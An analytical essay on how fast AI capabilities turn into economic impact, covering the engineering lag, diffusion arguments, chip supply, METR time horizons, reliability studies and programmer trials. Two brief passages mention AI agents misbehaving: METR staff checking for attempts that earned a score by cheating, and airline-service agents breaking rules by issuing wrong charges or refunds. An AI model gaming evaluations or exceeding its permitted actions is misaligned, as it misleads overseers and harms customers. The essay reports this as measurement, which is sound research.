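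However, his argument applies only to the quantity on the graph. A trend can't include obstacles that have not yet appeared, such as the shortage of chips when a single training run needs a large share of the world's supply. The compute requirement isn't part of the trend either. Kokotajlo's longer scenarios extended the trend in benchmark scores to about 2030, but their assumption that systems with superhuman scores would probably be broadly capable too was a judgement. A cautious forecaster should therefore widen the range for the requirement and multiply the estimated engineering time, but leave the measured growth rate alone unless there is a specific reason to expect it to change.

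Cotra also argued that if the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, almost any uncertainty makes a longer wait more likely, because there is so little room for a shorter one. When asked why she didn't apply this to twenty years as well, she said that wouldn't be unreasonable, but there were many more examples of difficult society-wide changes happening over twenty years than over four.

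### Whether demonstrations should come first

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, questioned whether schlep explained the lack of useful products at all. He argued that if models were already capable enough, somebody should have been able to show one completing a substantial software project under favorable laboratory conditions, which would not require a polished product or work on a company's old code. Nobody had done this in 2023, so he thought the models lacked important capabilities, including long-term memory and the ability to explore a problem over several days. He expected these to require new techniques, because there was little training data for work that takes days or weeks.

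Kokotajlo answered that he was claiming only that the models of 2023 could produce at least ten times as much economic value as they were producing then. He did not think they could replace 99% of remote workers, even after a century of engineering work. He compared them to the computers of 2000, which could have run several of today's large internet services before anyone had founded the companies. Newman agreed with the claim about economic value.

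Newman's test is useful because poor sales could result from either a weak model or a badly packaged one, and a laboratory demonstration can show which. For software, the result of the test has changed, and agents now come close to the demonstration he asked for. By 2025, they could complete self-contained programming tasks that take skilled people an hour or more, and Redwood Research has since found that they can often complete very large ones if the results are easy to check.

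Newman was still right about the models of 2023. Developers closed the gap partly by training later models with reinforcement learning to work through longer problems, not by packaging alone. But Redwood Research saw room for better scaffolds, which suggests that, for these tasks, some engineering work remained after the models had the capability. Newman's objection still has force for work whose results are hard to check, such as choosing a research direction or managing a department. Successful programming demonstrations don't show that a model could do such work with better software around it.

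### Electric factories and driverless cars

The economic historian Paul David studied why electricity took so long to raise productivity in factories. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in about 1900 electric motors still supplied only around 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The largest productivity gains came in the 1920s.

Early adopters typically replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. Later, manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Motors had worked well enough long before this, so most of the forty-year delay was diffusion. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used factory electrification as a precedent for AI in a World Bank presentation, because organisations that use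 AI will also have to change how they work.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why statistics can hide the early stages of such a change. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to train its staff and redesign its processes. Statisticians count the time this takes as an input, but mostly don't count the redesigned processes as output. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their normal work to reorganise the firm around AI. If sales fall by 10%, measured productivity falls by 10% too, although the firm may be building something valuable. When the new processes later increase sales, measured productivity rises by more than actual productivity. The economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

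The J-curve means that disappointing productivity figures in AI's first years are compatible with large gains later. But we would also see disappointing figures if firms were wasting their money, so we can't tell from the figures alone which is happening.

Driverless cars are a better example of the engineering lag, because companies had to make them dependable before they could sell rides. Cotra recalled in the 2023 debate that vision systems had seemed good enough for driving five or ten years earlier, except in rare or deliberately misleading situations. Developers then needed larger vision systems and a lot of work on the cars. Part of the delay therefore came from a lack of capability, which a sufficiently demanding test would have revealed.

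Several car companies had said that cars able to drive themselves without human supervision in limited areas would be on sale, or close to it, by 2021. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, mention that Allyn-Feuer correctly predicted in 2016 that this would not happen, because of the long tail of unusual situations.

Neither precedent fits all of AI. Factory owners had to replace machinery and buildings, but most firms can use an AI model through computers they already own. A driverless car's mistake can kill somebody, while a programmer can often test an agent's code and discard it if it fails. Driverless cars are therefore a better guide to AI in hospitals than to AI in software development.

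Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people who expect slow change tend to rely on the last 100 to 150 years of history, while people who expect rapid change look back about 10,000 years. Electricity, television and computers all arrived in the shorter period, yet the leading economies kept growing at about 2% a year. Over the longer period, growth accelerated from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. People who expect rapid change think this happened because larger populations produced more ideas, which supported still larger populations, and that AI and robots able to make more AI and robots would restart this feedback.

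Forecasts based on those two records differ because they rest on different assumptions about AI. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, AI resembles the earlier technologies and 2% is a reasonable starting point. If AI and robots can do all of it, the last 150 years contain no comparable case. The engineering lag occurs while people still have to do essential work, so the slower precedents are more relevant to it than to growth after full automation.

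### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for a long delay comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They mean that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society, as it did with those technologies. The chain has four stages, and each has its own speed limit:

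| Stage | What has to happen | Example of what slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Researchers crowd onto existing approaches |
| Innovation | Developers build products | A model does well in tests but is unreliable in use |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Users don't know which model suits their task |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Many parties have to agree |

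The engineering lag falls mainly in the innovation stage, while diffusion covers early adoption and adaptation. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, reports that the large number of AI papers may be discouraging new ideas among researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give a recent example of slow early adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, hardly any ChatGPT users were choosing them. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. As with InstructGPT, the capability was already available, but users needed a simpler way to reach it. Adaptation can take much longer. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

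A technology can also be widely adopted but used for little of people's working time. Narayanan's presentation reported that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people saved about a quarter of each hour in which they used AI. These figures date from before coding agents were common, so they are better evidence of how adoption begins than of how far it has gone.

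Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that the essay said so little about AI improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement would not remove the main obstacles, because these lie outside the AI system. This is convincing for air traffic control, where a smarter model can't make the institutions agree. It is less convincing for the innovation stage, because unreliability is a fault in the system itself and a better design might correct it.

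Their argument also has little bearing on AI laboratories. A laboratory that uses its own model for research doesn't need to find customers or wait for a change in the law, so it can start using a new capability while most firms are still deciding whether to buy the previous version. The economy could therefore change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect even if AI automated AI research within a few years.

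*ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that reliability lags behind capability and that organisations adopt AI slowly. It objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any previous technology. That could be true even if the change took fifty years, so the objection is no reason to shorten the estimated delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. This makes the thesis hard to test with benchmark scores. They have some evidence that capability and impact need separate forecasts. They say the technical predictions in a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo were eerily accurate, but his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has acknowledged.

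### Whether AI has to learn on the job

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would show which of them was right. Narayanan thought AI could learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside organisations. Developers would have to wait for those cases to occur, and customers might not want to take part while the system was still making mistakes.

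Cotra thought laboratories might avoid much of this by training models on games, code and simulations, where data is plentiful. For illustration, she suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of long, real-world examples needed to learn a job from ten million to 10,000. If customers supplied 1,000 examples a day, collecting ten million would take 27 years, while collecting 10,000 would take ten days. The engineering lag for such a job would therefore depend almost entirely on how well skills transfer from this training to the job. Cotra found it hard to get good measurements of learning from few examples, because outsiders can't easily confirm that a model doesn't already know what it is supposed to be learning.

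They also disagreed about why AI was unreliable. On one view, developers have to find and remove many kinds of error, which takes a long time. Cotra suspected that models mainly lacked one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If these reached a human level, reliability might improve in many jobs at once. Narayanan accepted that the gap between capability and reliability might not last long, but thought it probably would. He had seen no evidence that more compute alone would close it.

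An AI tool's usefulness also depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Narayanan found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents, because a bad report wastes some of the reader's time but a bad purchase costs money. This could explain why programmers benefited early, since they can usually check an agent's work before relying on it.

He would have changed his mind substantially if a small team had built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. A general personal assistant would also have changed his mind if, by 2025 or 2026, it could book flights and send emails well enough for him to want to use it. He would also have been impressed if developers had built almost any practical skill mostly in a laboratory, or if AI companies had begun letting AI lead teams and handle purchasing.

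These tests are more useful than another comparison with electricity because AI could pass or fail them within a few years. But success in an AI company would support Cotra's main concern more than it would refute Narayanan's account of the economy. She worried that companies would use AI mostly for their own research until it was very powerful, and that the effects would then reach everyone else suddenly. She pointed out that dangerous use can start with the least cautious people and doesn't have to wait for the most cautious employers to automate the last jobs.

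### Chips for a large AI workforce

Even a dependable system can't do much of the world's work without enough chips to run it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how many chips AI would need to do 10% of that work. The world's five billion workers work about ten trillion hours a year, so AI would have to supply one trillion hours. That would take about 250 million AI workers, each running half the time.

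Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that each AI worker would need between 1e16 and 1e18 FLOP per second, and that chips in 2038 would be 100 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100. Running this workforce would then require chips made from between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers. The world made about two million of the most advanced wafers in 2022, so at that rate production would take between two months and fifteen years. The chips would also need between 30 and 3,000 one-gigawatt power plants. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts in total.

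More money shortens this wait only up to a point, because a new chip factory takes three to five years to build. During the chip shortage that began in 2020, carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021 alone, when they made about eleven million fewer vehicles than they otherwise would have. Manufacturers took more than three years to catch up, even though cars use only about a tenth of the world's semiconductors and mostly don't need the most advanced kind.

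Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 46% chance that the world would have enough chips and power by 2043 to train and run the AI workforce. They treated seven levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion, as equally likely and averaged the chances of meeting each. They thought the world would almost certainly meet the two lowest levels, and gave it a 3% chance or less of meeting each of the three highest. The 46% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how much computation an AI worker would need.

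More recent figures make the low end look achievable sooner. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an H100 does 1e15 useful FLOP per second. On that assumption, 250 million AI workers would need 125 times the 2026 stock if each worker takes 1e16 FLOP per second, or 12,500 times if each takes 1e18. If the stock keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.3-fold a year, it would reach the first level in late 2031 and the second in 2037. Both dates depend on every AI chip doing this work and on factories and power plants sustaining the growth, which is much less likely over eleven years than over six. More efficient models would bring the dates forward.

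An AI laboratory would need far fewer chips than the wider economy to use AI engineers. Running a thousand of them would take 10,000 H100s at the low estimate and a million at the high one, and the largest data centre already has more computing power than that. This supports Kokotajlo's expectation that laboratories will use AI engineers first.

The delay caused by the chip shortage also shrinks as the forecast gets longer, whereas in the 2023 debate the fixed delay stays the same and the proportional one grows. In the low case, if a dependable system appeared at the start of 2028, the world would need almost four more years to build enough chips for 10% of its work. If the same system appeared in 2033, the world would already have enough.

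## Reliability in tests and in controlled experiments

A model can settle one insurance claim correctly and get the next one wrong. Researchers have measured how reliable AI agents are by having them repeat the same tasks and by running experiments on real work.

### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

Besides the 50% time horizon, METR reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Comparing the two shows how much shorter tasks must be for the model to succeed at the higher rate.

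The current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For the other tasks it relies on estimates. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new contractor, and somebody who knew the code would often be quicker. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR's staff look for attempts that earned the score by cheating.

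METR announced in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR has since changed the tasks and corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column shows how long the 80% horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon if it doubled every four months.

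| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4.8 hours | 27 minutes | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current estimate | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 | 13 |

The well-known factor of 11 for Opus 4.5 is out of date because the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled when METR changed the suite and the fit, though the model itself stayed the same. The new figure's 95% confidence interval, 21 to 105 minutes, includes the old figure.

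The conversion into months assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* supports this, with doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Progress has since sped up, and in its release note for the new suite, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. Making up a factor of 11 would take 14 months at this pace, compared with two years at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Both estimates assume waiting for better models. Engineers may be able to shorten the wait by adding checks or letting the agent try again.

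### How far to trust the latest horizons

The newest models can do most of METR's tasks, which makes their horizons hard to measure. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long those take a person. She had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she considered this much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR researcher David Rein giving the same caution: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version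 of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that the suite can't reliably measure anything longer.

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. Reliability may be falling behind, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could also be noise.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Forecasts that extrapolate the trend to a chosen horizon, as the AI Futures model does, can therefore rely on the slope more than on the starting point.

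An extra minute of human time also doesn't always make a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length below 2 minutes and above 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat range also makes an 80% horizon near half an hour hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in the success rate can correspond to a large change in task length.

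Witkin's *Against the METR graph* dismisses the results almost entirely because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small and biased. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes heavily. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary office work. But the measurements are still useful because METR uses the same kind of task for every model, so comparing an older model with a newer one shows real progress on that kind of task.

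### A constant rate of failure

METR hasn't measured horizons at 99% reliability, which many jobs would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves over every stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive sample decays. This half-life is the 50% horizon, so

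chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has only a one in four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. To find the horizon for a success rate p, solve the formula for the task length:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For 80%, this gives 0.223 ÷ 0.693, or about a third of the 50% horizon. The other values follow in the same way, and the last column again assumes a four-month doubling time:

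| Success rate | 50% horizon divided by | Wait for this horizon to reach the present 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 7 months |
| 90% | 6.6 | 11 months |
| 99% | 69 | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 693 | 38 months |

Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten and adds about 13 months to the wait. Ord estimated a wait of about four years for 99%, based on the seven-month doubling time that METR had reported when he wrote.

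The model would be true if a long task were a chain of short ones, the agent had to complete every link, and it couldn't recover from a mistake. When Ord fitted it to METR's results for six agents, it matched them about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a 12-hour task lasts eight half-lives, and the model predicts a success rate of 0.4%. The actual rate was above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that mistakenly allows only one half-life for each doubling of the task length.) People may be better than agents at noticing and repairing their mistakes, although averaging strong and weak performers together would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

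### Whether the risk falls as the task goes on

Recent models also depart from Ord's prediction that 80% horizons would be three times shorter than 50% horizons. Theirs are 5 to 10 times shorter. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the horizons alone, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For example, a hypothetical agent could face equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant risk of failure on each kind and a half-life of ten hours on the easy ones and one hour on the hard ones. Its overall success rate would be 80% at about 38 minutes and 50% at 2.6 hours, a ratio of 4.1 instead of 3.1. The average risk seems to fall with length only because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

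Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, two attempts at a one-hour task are as risky as one attempt at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are harder than others. The task length at which two attempts both succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon, and for four attempts it should be a quarter. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the ordinary horizon was only about 2.4 times as long as the four-attempt horizon. Agents therefore repeat their successes and failures more consistently than a constant risk of failure would allow.

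Zhao's own estimates for the best models mostly suggest either that the risk of failure rises during a task, perhaps because mistakes build up, or that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time they take people. They don't support Ord's revised view that the risk declines. But the result is much weaker when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed on people, where none of the ten leading models differed clearly from a constant risk of failure. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code for the paper, so an independent check would be valuable.

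In real research work, agents' success rates fall more gently as tasks get longer than Ord's first model predicts. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A constant rate of failure would have cut 46% to about 21%. The tasks in the two groups may differ in kind, so the comparison can't explain why the drop is smaller. It does show that agents can be unreliable on fairly short tasks and still succeed at many longer ones.

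The choice of model matters most at high reliability. Opus 4.5's current 50% horizon is 4.9 hours, and these are three ways to extrapolate its 99% horizon:

- A constant rate of failure gives about 4 minutes.
- METR's own curve gives about 46 seconds.
- A curve with a declining risk of failure, known as a Weibull curve, gives about 22 seconds if it passes through the measured 50% and 80% horizons.

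If the 99% horizon doubles every four months, it would take 24, 34 or 39 months to reach 4.9 hours. The shortest estimate could therefore be 15 months too low.

METR explains that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Even if an agent passed every task in a new suite, the suite would need about 300 independent tasks to establish with 95% confidence that the agent's true success rate was at least 99%. Faulty tasks also matter much more at this level. If 1% of the tasks had scoring errors, a perfect agent would appear 99% reliable, and an agent that really was 99% reliable would appear twice as likely to fail as it was.

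### What repeated attempts can fix

An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This pattern limits how much engineers can gain by letting an agent try again. Suppose a perfect check identifies correct work and the agent may make four attempts at each task. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would complete 94% of the tasks. If a third of the tasks always succeeded, a third always failed and the rest had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, it would complete 65%, and more attempts would never raise that above 67%.

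If people can tell which tasks belong to the dependable third, they can already give those to an agent without checking every result. An agent that is unreliable on average can still be dependable in a narrow role if the insurer knows which claims not to give it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these properties separately from accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other has 26 customer service tasks for an airline, in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the tools fail.

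Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

(2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, while an agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the others scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but only the second lets its user learn which tasks to trust it with.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. It improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general assistant tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

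Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. For example, a model that was 80% confident on average succeeded about 80% of the time. But on the general assistant tasks, they hadn't become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An engineer needs a model to do this in order to decide which cases to pass to a person. The newest models also broke the airline's rules less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

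These results are evidence against the idea that more capable agents are automatically more reliable, but the flat trend depends partly on how the researchers measured reliability. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, and it becomes less consistent when it starts to succeed occasionally. An agent can therefore become much more useful without a higher score. The researchers also used only one scaffold on each benchmark, and a better scaffold could have made the agents more dependable. They excluded safety from the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, similarly recommends examining all of an agent's actions instead of just the result, since most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

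### Trials of programmers using AI

Benchmarks don't measure the time a person spends writing instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its work. METR included this time in a randomized trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

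Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. They knew the code extremely well and worked to high standards that were often unwritten. This is about the hardest setting for an AI assistant, so the result is a poor estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed in general. It is better evidence that people can't reliably judge how much time AI saves them.

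The developers' estimate in the trial was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which affects how much weight to give later surveys. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff believed its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An error of the same size would leave most of that gain intact, but nobody knows whether errors stay so small when people use AI for work they would not otherwise have attempted.

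METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number in the table means that AI saved time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

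Both results in the follow-up are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial was therefore likely to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. The returning developers' result suggests a real improvement since early 2025, but its size is very uncertain because of this selection of developers and tasks. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

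### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases the test writers thought of. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and likely to cause trouble later. METR examined this difference in August 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in its first trial. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was good enough to add to the projects without changes. METR estimated that even the code that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time a developer would have taken to do the task from scratch.

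In March 2026, METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by AI agents and decided whether they would merge them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told to treat them differently. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR treated 68% approval as a full score. Even after this correction, they would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions.

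Rejection by a maintainer is less final than failing a test, because a human programmer would normally read the comments and revise the code. The agents had no chance to do this. The study therefore shows that users shouldn't merge test-passing code without review, but not that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. Ordinary engineering work, such as giving the agent the project's style rules and having a second agent review its code, may remove some of the shortfall.

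### Whole projects and open questions

Programming is unusually easy to test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, video animation and game development. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Reviewers compared each AI agent's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

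The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Treating the projects as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 5%. Many of the failed submissions were incomplete or of poor quality. This score is a baseline for 2025 agents, and later ones may do considerably better.

It also shows that a model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its performance on other work. A typical project in the index takes about 12 hours, which matches Opus 4.6's horizon, but Opus 4.6 wouldn't necessarily complete half of these projects. Animation and architecture require an agent to inspect images and 3D models that no automatic test can score, and a client may reject the whole job over one badly drawn wall.

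In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the kind of work that matters most for forecasts of rapid AI progress. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each paper. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training.

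The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on either research question. The original authors graded the results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Still, it is informative that the same agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research. Their software already worked, so more work on tools and software would not obviously have helped them.

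METR's latest evaluations point to the same weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

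OpenAI's internal figures fall between these extremes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses them to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what agents can do in real research. He is right that a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a much shorter horizon than METR's suite does. However, that rate rose from 23% in March to 46% by October, so agents can be unreliable on real tasks and still improve quickly. The average also hides large differences between tasks, since agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

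Physical work also depends on the user's skill in carrying out what a model explains. In a randomized trial of 153 novices, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that access to mid-2025 language models gave no significant gain over internet access alone in completing a set of biology laboratory tasks. The novices with models had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

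### Older models and inexperienced users

By the time researchers publish a careful trial, companies have usually released better models. The developers in METR's first trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was about an hour. Opus 4.6 came out a year later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. So a company can't use the trial's 19% slowdown to decide whether to use AI for programming now, but the result is still a useful warning against trusting developers' own impressions.

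Trials can also test people before they have learned to use the tools. More than half of the developers in the first trial had never used Cursor, and the only one with more than 50 hours' experience with it worked faster with AI. One person's result proves very little, but it shows why a trial of new users may underestimate how much AI can help them after a few months. Teams could take even longer to reorganise their work around AI, and an experiment that randomises one task at a time can't capture any gain from doing so.

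If researchers wait until people have enough experience with AI, they face the problem METR had in its follow-up, where developers who had come to rely on AI wouldn't do some of their tasks without it. Researchers could instead randomize whole teams for several months, or compare different AI tools so that nobody has to work without one. But the models would be out of date again by the time the team trials ended, and comparing tools would measure the advantage of one over another, not the total effect of AI.

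## What companies and AI laboratories show about the delay

Company records can cover the same people for many months while their tools and habits change, which a trial that randomises single tasks can't do. But companies and employees choose when to use AI, so it is harder to tell from these records how much of a change AI caused.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through such a change. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from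 January 2024 to April 2026.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase took ten months, even though the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit how much its engineers could spend on the tools. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound rather than what an average software company should expect.

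AI didn't cause the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Only 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest came with continued use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

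The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. An insurer with thirty-year-old software should therefore expect to wait longer for gains from AI than a new company.

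Developers made about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and about twice as many after nine months. This growth could have come from practice or from improvements in the models over the same period. If practice is the reason, a firm that starts now will need most of a year to catch up. But if the models are, it can have much of the gain at once, and earlier firms were mostly waiting for better models. The company's records can't show which explanation is right, because when the researchers tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, they found one as large as the effects of the real releases.

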